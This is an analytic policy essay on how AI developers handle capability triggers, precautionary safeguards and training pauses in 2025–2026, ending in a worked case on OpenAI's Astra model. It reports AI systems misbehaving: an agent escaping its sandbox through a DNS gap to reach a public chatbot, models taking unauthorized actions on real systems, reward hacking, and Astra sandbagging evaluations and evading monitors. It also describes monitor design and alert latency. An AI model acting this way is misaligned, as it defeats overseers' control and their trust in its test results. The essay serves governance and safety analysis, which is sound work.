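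| Trials by seven biosafety and biosecurity experts | An average success rating of about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10 |

The experts thought the agent would particularly help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. Beginners would still need practical skills, and the agent made errors that could set back even a semi-experienced person by months. Since the threshold concerns novices, this evidence alone might have supported leaving the model below it.

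OpenAI argued that its previous models were already on the cusp of High, and that several recent improvements, each apparently minor, could together push a model over the threshold. This is a sound reason for precaution, and it applies to any trigger that compares a model only with its predecessor. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy reduced the problem by comparing each model with the last one that was fully assessed.

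The system also seems to have changed while outsiders were testing it. During two sets of questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, the agent stopped working through long chains of searches and began to answer after a single step of about 15 seconds. Its scores on those questions fell below o3's and probably understate what the agent could do in its usual form. Testers therefore need a fixed snapshot of the system even for a short assessment.

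The safeguards included refusing prompts that might be meant to help someone make a biological weapon and flagging suspicious requests for expert review, according to Fortune (2025). The following month, OpenAI treated a version of GPT-5 as High on the same grounds, again without definitive evidence, and by then precaution was becoming its normal practice for biology.

### More testing after an alert

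Google's response to an alarm for Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025 was closer to the third default. The March version reached the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift Level 1, one of the company's critical levels for cyberattacks, but not the level itself. Google said in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) that models might reach the level in the foreseeable future. Its response plan included testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards.

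When Google released an updated version of the model in May, it repeated some of the cybersecurity tests and relied on the March results for every other area. On one set of 48 challenges, the March version had solved 21 and the May version solved 22. Google concluded that the new version was also below the critical level. Focusing the new tests on cybersecurity was reasonable, because the alert had shown that a small gain would matter most there. However, Google had to assume that the update, which notably improved the model's coding, had not brought it close to a critical level in any other area.

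Neither part of Google's plan directly reduced what a user could do with the released model. In the earlier formula, more frequent tests reduce S and faster work on safeguards reduces L, but neither changes the current risk. The plan was enough if the closer study was right that Gemini was still below the critical level, but its two steps would not have limited the harm if the study had missed something. Version 2.0 of the framework from Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, offered stronger responses: security measures against theft of the weights and deployment measures such as filters for misuse.

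Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the cyber alert threshold, as Gemini 3 Pro had, according to Google's model card as quoted by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' documents. Google found the newer model more capable but still below the critical level, and it continued to deploy safeguards. A developer in this position should strengthen its interim measures as its models get closer to the critical level, even if each assessment finds them still below it.

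### Writing the safety case early

Anthropic took another approach to version 2.2's threshold for AI research, the ability to replace an entry-level researcher. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have had to explain in writing the main risks from models with harmful goals and how it had reduced them. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's abilities. In February 2026 it placed Opus 4.6 below the threshold, but the judgment had become so difficult and subjective that Anthropic did not want to rely on that judgment alone.

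The idea came from a pilot report on Opus 4, which Anthropic (2025) wrote as practice for models that would cross the threshold. By writing such a report for Opus 4.6, Anthropic did what the threshold would have required without first settling whether the model had reached it. For a danger that depends on a model's goals, this is a useful way to avoid the question of capability, because staff can study how the model behaves and what it could do without being caught or stopped. Those findings are worth having whether or not the model has reached the threshold.

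Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 argued that the risk that the model would tamper with an organization's work and cause a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". It argued that models trained by Anthropic's current methods were unlikely to have persistent dangerous goals, that tests had found none in Opus 4.6, and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals. It also argued that, given the monitoring and security in place, the model had limited ability to carry out complex long-term plans unnoticed.

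Part of this case rested on the model's similarity to Opus 4.5, which had shown no signs of such goals in wide use. Anthropic warned that it could not use this argument for all future models, because it works only when the predecessor is similar and not dramatically less capable. A sudden jump in capability would therefore weaken this part of the safety case while making the case more necessary.

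The report's timing was also imperfect. Anthropic deployed Opus 4.6 internally before the public launch, used it heavily for its own coding and research, and planned to publish the report shortly after the launch. The report couldn't protect anyone in the weeks before it was written, though the monitoring it describes could.

After reading an unredacted version, METR found in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places. However, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic's February Risk Report had not adequately supported a separate conclusion that catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. An early safety case is a safeguard only if outsiders can find its weak points and the developer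 fixes them.

Later events suggest that the caution was justified. Version 3 has a different research threshold, which Anthropic can meet if AI probably helps to double the pace of progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July 2026 models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On November 9, Anthropic said, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day, it said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true. Anthropic acted on a forecast instead of waiting for a model that clearly qualified, which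 is sensible when capability is growing faster than testers can confirm it.

### Whether precaution makes confirmation pointless

A developer that applies full safeguards before the result is in may seem to have little reason to finish the study. Outsiders can also be confused by the difference between applying safeguards as a precaution and applying them because a model is known to need them. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* wondered how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one that Anthropic treated as if it had.

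The cost example shows when the objection is right. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the alarm is correct, and the next model, due in 13 weeks, will need full safeguards anyway. A study that cleared the current model immediately would save the developer 10 units a week for 13 weeks, or 130 units. The chance of that outcome is 50%, so the study is worth 65 units. If the study takes six weeks, only seven weeks of savings remain and its value falls to 35 units. If it takes all 13 weeks, it saves nothing, which is roughly what happened with the laboratory trial that Anthropic supported.

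The result has uses besides removing safeguards. The developer still has to know how far the model is from the next threshold, where its current protections would be too weak. Both companies continued to check this. Anthropic ruled out the need for ASL-4, and OpenAI had experts test whether its model could help design new biological threats. A detailed study can also show which steps the model helps with, so that engineers can block that help without restricting other work.

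Confirmation matters to other companies and governments too. Anthropic hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade them to act, but found that its own uncertainty weakened its case. A company can protect its own users on the basis of a suspicion, but it will struggle to persuade a competitor to do the same. This is a good reason to continue the research, although studying a representative model thoroughly may be better than repeating a slow study for each release.

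Precautionary safeguards can also burden users who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic accepted that its classifiers would sometimes block legitimate requests and make the model more expensive to run. It expected this to affect only a narrow range of traffic, but an average across all users doesn't show how unevenly the burden falls. A virologist may run into a biological weapons filter several times a day, while someone asking for travel advice will never notice it.

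Anthropic responded by keeping the filters narrow and exempting vetted organizations from some of them, while continuing to monitor those organizations' use. This is better than removing the filters for everyone, as long as small laboratories can get exemptions quickly. Developers should also count wrongly blocked requests during the assessment, because the harm from unneeded safeguards is one of the few quantities in the calculation that they can measure directly.

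In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for classifying ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence. But a classification reduces risk only through the safeguards it triggers. In a forum post titled *ChatGPT Agent*, a critic complained that OpenAI had not said whether its security controls for High capability were in place, and that its standard was too vague for outsiders to check. A developer that treats a model as dangerous should list the protections it has switched on, including those against theft, and state what result would let it switch them off.

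## Pausing training or holding back a model

Interim safeguards make a model harder to steal or misuse, but its developer can keep improving it. A pause stops some of that improvement. However, companies and reporters use "pause" for several different measures, so a company can truthfully announce one while its strongest model keeps improving.

### Four things a developer can stop

| What the developer stops | Growth this stops | Growth that continues |
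|---|---|---|
| Training | Changes to the weights, from pretraining, reinforcement learning or merges | Better scaffolding, larger token budgets, new research ideas |
| Internal deployment | Staff's work on the scaffolding, and the model's help with research | Training, and whatever customers do with a released version |
| Public release | Customers' and attackers' work on the scaffolding, and fine-tuning through the developer's products | Training, staff use and work on the successor |
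| Use of the model to build its successor | The extra research speed that the new model provides | Training of the model itself, and research with older models |

Only a training pause keeps the current weights identical to the tested snapshot, and only if testers take the snapshot when training stops. Even then, the pause may delay growth more than prevent it. Researchers can run small experiments while the large run is paused and apply what they learned when it restarts, much as gw thinks OpenAI released a backlog of pretraining improvements in early 2026. Developers should therefore repeat the trigger check soon after a restart rather than at the next scheduled date.

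Holding back a release protects the public from the model but doesn't keep the assessment current. If training continues for three months while the release is on hold, the version ready for release will be three months newer than the one testers studied.

Internal deployment overlaps with building a successor, because staff who write training code with a model are doing both. A developer can separate the two by purpose, for example by letting staff use the new model for safety tests but not to write training code, produce training data or run experiments. Managers would have to enforce this rule job by job, and outsiders would find it hard to check whether staff were following it.

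OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets different restrictions for different levels of danger. At the High level, OpenAI may keep training a model but does not deploy it before sufficiently reducing the risks. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, even for a model it does not plan to release. This could mean pausing a training run until the safeguards are ready.

Pausing training at the trigger can replace part of the safety margin. The earlier worked example needed a margin of about four at the baseline rate of progress and more than ten at the doubled rate, partly because effective compute kept growing during the ten weeks it took to finish the assessment and install safeguards. If training had stopped at the trigger, one week into that period, margins of about 2.7 and 4.9 would have been enough. The smaller margins would let the trigger fire later, with fewer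 false alarms. These figures leave out gains from scaffolding. Each remaining false alarm would also be far more disruptive, because it would halt training. With quarterly checks and six-week assessments, if a model set off the alarm at every check, its training would be paused for six weeks out of every thirteen.

### The training pause in version 2.2

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy contained a narrower training pause, which was about theft. It worked in three steps:

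1. Anthropic decided that an existing model needed the ASL-3 security standard, which the company had not yet put in place.
2. Staff compared the model in training with the existing one.
3. If the model in training was at least as capable, Anthropic would pause its training until the security standard was in place and was sufficient for that model.

Anthropic had to stop training, and not just release, because more training makes the weights more worth stealing.

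The pause depended on a decision that the existing model needed stronger security, so it did not cover the assessment interval. In the invented case, training could have continued from the trigger on March 8 to the decision on April 19. For a model just below a threshold, the policy had a milder option, which was to let training continue in steps smaller than fourfold. With a twofold limit, a model growing at the baseline rate would be due for another assessment after 3.8 months instead of 7.6.

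When Anthropic first treated a model as needing ASL-3, in May 2025, it had the protections ready at launch, so the condition for a pause was not met. The next security standard would have been much harder to meet. According to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), it corresponded to Security Level 4 on the research organization RAND's scale, which means protection against theft by governments. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, has claimed that the level above that isn't currently possible. A rule that stops training until security is ready is a much heavier burden if the work takes years rather than weeks.

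Anthropic's policies also allowed exceptions. Under the first, it could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. The second version had a broader exception. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards. It would then invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. GovAI points out that this made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle. But the exception was in a footnote, and many people believed the promise to pause was binding.

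### Why Anthropic dropped the commitment

Anthropic's main argument for version 3 is that the danger to the public depends on every developer. It argues that if a careful company paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this has not yet happened but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

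GovAI describes a second reason, which applies directly to confirmatory assessments. If a positive result means expensive safeguards or a pause, the executives who make the decision have a motive to call the result negative or leave it undecided. Without an automatic pause, they lose less by admitting that a model is dangerous, but the admission also achieves less because it doesn't require a pause.

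The current policy, version 3.4, covers three competitive situations:

- Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one. It will then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make strong safety arguments. It will then delay its own highly capable models until they match or exceed those competitors' overall level of protection.
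- A competitor has adopted a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay anything.

"Highly capable" refers to the threshold for automated AI research, so a model that crossed only a biological weapons threshold would not activate either promise to delay. Anthropic now says it has met the research threshold, so the main uncertainty is its competitors. It would be hard to find clear evidence that no rival is close while OpenAI reports rapid progress in its own research. Models from several companies also escaped their test environments in the summer of 2026, which makes strong evidence that every rival is careful just as hard to find. Anthropic makes no firm promise to pause when rivals are close and their safeguards are uncertain, which will be the case most of the time.

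Anthropic does say it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases, as it clarified in version 3.1 in April 2026. If Anthropic judges that the industry's risk is high and relies heavily on its rivals' risks to justify going ahead, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. The report must also explain what Anthropic has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation.

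GovAI's analysts were rather negative about the change at first but grew more positive as they studied it. They still think it makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Under the old rule, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have attracted public scrutiny and possibly regulation, while a real pause could have persuaded others that the danger was serious. If Anthropic instead admits in a Risk Report that the risk is too high but defends the release, that won't have the same effect. The analysts also suggest promises that Anthropic could easily have made without waiting for competitors, such as requiring board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability level.

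But the analysts had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they consider the alternatives worse. Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, or it could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk its own models added.

This defense is persuasive for an open-ended pause that lasts until a company can keep out government spies, but much weaker for a pause of a few weeks while testers check a warning. Neither version 2.2 nor version 3.4 commits to a short pause of this kind, although a developer could promise one without much risk of losing its position.

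### OpenAI's stop in September 2026

On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run reached the public internet during a search task. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had meant to send the agent's traffic to a stored, offline copy of the web. The agent found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026) reports that the agent used this gap to send queries to a public chatbot. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) adds that OpenAI's monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later.

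OpenAI stopped the affected run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference (ordinary running of a model with tools) for its most capable models. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the company announced this on September 25 and resumed on October 1, after a pause of 11 days. The wider pause may have been shorter, because OpenAI said it decided on it "subsequently", after stopping the first run. ChatGPT and the company's public programming interface kept working throughout.

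The pause therefore at least largely covered three of the four activities. Without tools, these models could do little agentic work for staff and little to help build their successors. Public products continued as before.

Because OpenAI also stopped evaluations, any confirmatory assessment that needed these models to use tools had to wait. The wait would not have made the result out of date, since the weights weren't changing, but it would have delayed the decision. A developer that pauses after a containment failure should expect the assessment interval to grow by about the length of the pause, and any interim safeguards have to last that much longer.

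OpenAI acted because a safeguard had failed, not because a test score had crossed a trigger. In its safety case, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitors would detect any attempt that succeeded. The network restrictions failed, though the monitors did detect the failure. Before restarting, OpenAI required confirmation that it had closed the gap and further red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

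A condition that staff can test is much better than a promise to resume when things seem safer. But OpenAI both set the condition and decided that it had met it. Kahn also points out that OpenAI had already strengthened its sandboxes after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, and the September escape suggests that this first effort was not enough. OpenAI resumed training in offline environments. It planned a new run with additional alignment measures instead of restarting the affected one, so it gave up some of that run's progress.

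OpenAI published safety-case guidelines on September 28, while the pause was still in force. The guidelines would require staff to justify continuing a run, whereas the usual default is to continue unless there is a reason to stop.

### Anthropic's pauses and delays

Anthropic had also interrupted parts of its training before November. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, describes three cases. In February, the company undid three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview after signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing the assigned task properly. For example, the model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Returning to an earlier checkpoint removes capability growth that has already happened, which a pause cannot do.

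In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments (the sets of tasks models practice on) for about a month. Staff had been producing environments faster than the company could vet them, and during the freeze they flagged more than 10% for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could game. The freeze did not apply to training as a whole.

The third case followed incidents that became public on July 30 and August 4, in which Claude models took unauthorized actions on real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and some of its cyber evaluations for a time. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that in mid-August Anthropic was arguing that it did not need to pause its most capable models while its safeguards held. The partial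 pause was probably already under way. The pause and the argument are compatible, since most training could continue, but nobody could have worked out from the argument that some training had stopped. Companies should say which activities they have paused and for which models.

*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on two of the further measures he announced on November 30. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable ones. It had also delayed full internal deployment of one model and limited staff use of it while testing continued and the company strengthened its monitoring and controls.

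There was also a six-week delay, which journalists describe differently. Johnson applies it to the release of the latest model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, writes that Anthropic had pushed back training of its next-generation model by at least six weeks. Delaying training also delays the stronger weights, whereas delaying only the release means the model can improve for another six weeks before the public gets it.

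The stated reasons suggest Anthropic may have made two separate decisions. Better misuse classifiers are mainly useful before a release. Nolan links the six weeks to tighter weight security and better alignment, and both are worth having before a stronger model exists. Both journalists report that Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

### Waiting before a model helps build the next

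Amodei also proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a significantly more powerful model to advance the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version itself.

A longer wait gives testers more time to study a model before it writes code or produces data for its successor. Fourteen days is enough for some of the shorter assessments that the Frontier Model Forum describes, but it is only about half as long as Anthropic once expected a comprehensive assessment to take. After a 14-day wait, a model could start work on its successor before testers have a confirmatory result. Sixty days would leave room for a month-long assessment and some work on safeguards. In the invented case, the safeguards were not working until 63 days after the trigger, so 60 days would have been slightly too short, but 90 would have been enough.

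The wait would slow progress less than its length suggests. METR's figures for Anthropic are a 1.9-fold speed-up, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. AI help would then account for 38% of the current pace (0.72 of 1.9), or about 11 of the 29 points a year that Anthropic was gaining on its version of the capability index. Removing all AI help would reduce the company's gain by 0.4 points over 14 days and by 1.8 to 2.7 points over 60 to 90 days. The real effect should be smaller, because staff could keep using older models.

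A developer needs to have testers ready when the waiting period begins, because one that starts with two weeks of paperwork would achieve very little. According to Johnson, Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. This could save days of negotiation.

### Capability triggers or failed safeguards

| Date in 2026 | What the company stopped or delayed | Stated reason |
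|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic undid three days of reinforcement learning | Signs of reward hacking |
| Summer | Anthropic paused higher-risk training environments and some cyber evaluations | Unauthorized actions by models during tests |
| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | A gap in network restrictions |
| November | Anthropic delayed general release | Misuse classifiers below the standard that stronger models require |
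| November | Anthropic limited staff use of a new model | More testing, and stronger monitoring and controls |
| November | Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks | Security and alignment work |

In none of these cases did a developer pause to confirm the result after a capability trigger fired. The closest is OpenAI's earlier two-week pause, announced in August, which the company attributed partly to preliminary evidence about Astra's cyber capabilities.

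The November delays were also partly about growing capability, not just failed safeguards. Amodei said they were proactive and that no incident had prompted them. But he also said that Anthropic's classifiers fell short of what more capable models require, so the same classifiers might have been acceptable for a weaker model. Capability growth can therefore make a safeguard inadequate, and a pause necessary, even if no test score has crossed a trigger. Anthropic had announced 20 days earlier that it met its research threshold, though neither Johnson nor Nolan connects the delays to that announcement.

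Companies find it easier to act on a failure than on a test score, because nobody has to agree on what a score means once an agent has escaped. But by then the harm may already have happened. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who called the summer's pauses a good first step but asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing" in place of ad hoc decisions. A pause linked to a trigger would be more predictable, provided the company published the trigger and let outsiders check the scores.

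### Whether a lone pause helps less careful rivals

Suppose a careful developer is three months ahead of its nearest rival and both improve equally fast. An 11-day pause would leave it about 2.6 months ahead, and a six-week pause about 1.6 months ahead. A six-month pause would leave it three months behind, and the safety of the most capable model would then depend on the rival. If the rival is less careful, the pause could increase the total danger.

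This argument is strongest for misuse after release. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can use any company's model, so one company's restraint protects the public only until another releases a model equally useful to attackers. The argument is much weaker for agents that escape from their sandboxes. The escape of OpenAI's agent would have been just as harmful if a rival had also been careless, and OpenAI could prevent a repeat by fixing its network, whatever other companies did. Stolen weights fall in between, because a thief gains less once similar weights are available elsewhere.

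Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a general stop or pause "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits and that developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He still wants the industry to slow down. He believes a leading company can pull others toward better practices because job candidates, customers and journalists reward the company for those practices, and competitors then copy them.

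Amodei admits that being ahead also accelerates the whole field, which is the point Anthropic's critics press hardest. In the November article, Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months, some arguing that it had pushed the industry closer to AI systems that build their own successors. If they are right, the lead Anthropic would give up by pausing is itself part of the danger. This is hard to settle from outside because no one can observe how fast competitors would have moved without Anthropic.

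The commercial penalty for pausing is also less certain than the argument assumes. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the November announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have expected the delay to be short, but the rise does not suggest that they saw a six-week delay as a disaster.

A company can limit the loss by keeping pauses short and fixing their end in advance, either by date or by a test that staff must pass. OpenAI lost 11 days to the September pause. Short pauses add up if alarms are frequent, so a company that relied on short pauses would need accurate triggers or a way to keep most of its training going.

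Shared thresholds would reduce the problem further. If all the leading companies stop at the same capability level for the same length of time, none falls behind the others. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, which asked the US government to help build a way to slow development if needed. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. In its policy proposals, OpenAI plans to develop standards with other frontier companies, with or without government support. It also calls for compatible international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop", even if this holds back capabilities.

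Companies would need to use the same tests as well as the same thresholds. Otherwise the company with the weakest elicitation would report the lowest scores and pause last, which would reward poor testing. Outside evaluators embedded in every company could reduce this problem by running the same tasks with the same tools and token budgets. Anthropic wants any such mechanism to be lawful as well as verifiable. This limits the options, because competitors who agree to hold back products may break antitrust law.

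Legislation would avoid that difficulty and bind companies that refuse to volunteer. Amodei's outline covers risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. According to Johnson, Amodei suggests slowing development either by limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research or by blocking the training and deployment of new models until they have suitable safeguards. Amodei prefers the second because it gives companies a reason to build safer technology. A federal center could decide when a pause is warranted.

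Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. The objection has some merit, because large companies can afford auditors and embedded evaluators more easily than small ones can, and a wait that applied to everyone would help today's leaders keep their positions. But a waiting period for significantly more powerful models mainly restricts the companies that can build them, and Anthropic has said that such rules should spare smaller developers unnecessary work. Lawmakers could address much of the objection by applying the rules only above a high level of capability and by giving the decision to officials with no financial interest in the result.

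A US law would not bind developers in China, so the competition argument would still apply between countries. Amodei's answer is to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping the export controls that limit its access to advanced chips. This assumes that the controls preserve a large enough US lead to allow for the pauses. If the lead were three months and a Chinese competitor did not pause, a single 90-day wait could use up most of it, depending on how much the wait slowed American companies.

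## A worked case: OpenAI's Astra in 2026

OpenAI faced most of these choices at once in August 2026, when it suspected that a model in development had reached the highest danger level in its framework. It published accounts of the case on August 7, August 18, September 1 and September 3. Outsiders can follow the case closely from these accounts, although they omit some of the five dates.

| Date | What OpenAI has made public about Astra |
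|---|---|
| Snapshot taken | No date, and no name for the version |
| Trigger crossed | August 6, when OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level. It announced this the next day |
| Result ready | Some time between August 18, when the evidence was still preliminary, and September 1 |
| Decision made | September 1 at the latest |
| Safeguards working | In stages from August. By September 1 OpenAI considered them sufficient for release, which came on September 3 |

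### The first warning

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

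The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one level lower, at High. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, Sol could find flaws and pieces of attacks but could not complete an attack on a well-protected target by itself. OpenAI had released its first model rated High for cybersecurity in February, about six months before the warning about Astra.

The preliminary evidence came from expert judgment and a few days of internal tests, which showed significant advances in coding and cybersecurity. This evidence was enough to justify precautions, but outsiders could not check it because OpenAI published no scores on August 7 and did not name the tests.

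OpenAI immediately restricted Astra's network access and tools, strengthened the protection of its weights and paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security rules. It also planned tests with government agencies and outside safety organizations. Axios' *Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required.

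### What stopped and what kept running

OpenAI was already tightening its controls after another of its models attacked Hugging Face in July, so it is hard to tell which restrictions the warning about Astra caused.

The two-week pause is the main example. On August 18, OpenAI linked it to both events. On September 1, OpenAI wrote that it had paused certain training, including some of Astra's, after the July incident. The dates fit the second account better. OpenAI described the pause in the past tense on August 18, so if it had lasted two full weeks by then, it began by August 4, two days before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. The pause probably wasn't a response to the trigger, though it may have limited how much Astra changed during the assessment.

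| Activity | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Paused for two weeks, followed by smaller-scale work under stricter controls |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on August 18. A large run, apparently this one, restarted on August 28 |
| Astra training and evaluations that met the new security rules | Continued |
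| Other work with Astra | Paused until staff had moved it to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment research |
| Some smaller experimental runs | Still on hold on September 1 |

The rule for Astra was a sensible compromise between stopping all work and changing nothing. Each workload could continue once it met the stricter standard, so the assessment did not have to wait for every system at the company to meet it. OpenAI reported that a "significant number" of workloads were still paused on August 18 but gave no total, so outsiders can't tell how much the rule slowed Astra.

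OpenAI restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra four days before it published its conclusion about the current version. OpenAI made the restart conditional on better security and safety in the training environment, and did not mention the result of the Astra assessment. A successor was therefore already gaining capability when OpenAI announced its finding.

### Monitoring during the assessment

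OpenAI's August 18 post describes a monitoring system with several stages. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it writes. They pass suspicious cases to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and its use of tools. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding a concern. If the alert is among the most serious, staff then have 30 minutes to confirm that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. Even when everything works, the model could therefore continue a dangerous action for up to an hour.

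OpenAI required this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as Sol. On August 7 it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. Constantin reports that the model in the July incident had not been monitored because, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated it. If a developer bases its monitoring on an estimate of a model's ability, it will monitor too little when the estimate is too low. Monitoring every use of Astra with tools removed that weakness, but only for Astra.

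The monitoring used roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitored, though this varied widely by type of work. Constantin overstates this by calling it "a fifth of the machine". If monitored inference took up a third of a company's computing power, the monitoring would add about 7% to the total.

The system was also less reliable for Astra than for its predecessor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published at release, describes tests in which staff told the model to avoid detection. In those tests, Astra could deliberately do badly on evaluations without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning, and in tests of normal behavior it broke security rules less often than Sol. Still, OpenAI relied heavily on reading the model's reasoning, which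 was becoming less informative.

### Rewriting the rules partway through

In the August 18 post, OpenAI also said it would revise its Preparedness Framework. It wanted a single approach to monitoring, alignment and security that covered training as well as release, and it planned to involve outside organizations. The July incident, which happened during testing, had shown the need for this.

OpenAI did not move the threshold to suit the result of Astra's assessment, which a company could do by rewriting its rules partway through. OpenAI's posts of August 7 and September 1 define the Critical level in the same words, and it still used the High and Critical levels for the model it released in November.

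### From "may" to "meets"

OpenAI had retired the tests it used for the High level because its models now scored too well on them for the results to be useful. Astra's and Sol's scores differed widely on the replacement tests. Irregular, the outside security company that had earlier worked with AISI, ran the last two tests in this table.

| Test | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Working out how 262 compiled programs function without their source code, with four tries each | 99.2% solved | 68.7% solved |
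| Breaking 22 pieces of software similar to those in OpenAI's own systems | 10 | 1 |
| Finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, 226 challenges | 86 | 34 |
| Ten long attack scenarios, solved at least once | 9 | 6 |

Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI gave this result little weight because the model had probably seen some of the flaws in its training data. In one case, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used a different one from its training data instead. OpenAI then built a new set of 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August, after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than Sol on these too, and found two previously unknown flaws while doing so. Given the dates of the flaws, OpenAI probably finished this benchmark during the assessment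 interval. It is harder to say which of the other tests were new, since experts had already contributed to the August 6 conclusion.

Most of these benchmarks could not settle the question, because the Critical level is about unknown flaws in well-protected systems. The most direct evidence came from tests in which OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard research tools, then supervised without offering ideas. Astra could use the web and up to 64 subagents, or helper copies. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a widely used browser. The experts then discovered that this copy of the browser lacked some of the official release's protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra started from an ordinary user account and gained full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

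Without the second browser test, the experts would have accepted the first success and counted a weakened browser as a well-protected target. A slower assessment should catch this kind of error, and correcting it took half a day.

These results are strong evidence that Astra could do what the first condition describes, but weaker evidence that it could do so in "many" systems. OpenAI's expert tests covered a browser and an operating system, and the threshold does not specify a number. Irregular saw successful attacks on browsers, phones and cloud databases but none on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges in Irregular's main test. Irregular tested Astra without public internet access, while OpenAI's experts allowed it, and the two may also define "hardened" differently. Saying that Astra "meets" the threshold therefore required a judgment about how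 far a few results generalize. OpenAI was right to apply the label anyway, since waiting for a longer list of successful attacks would have meant treating a very capable model as less dangerous in the meantime.

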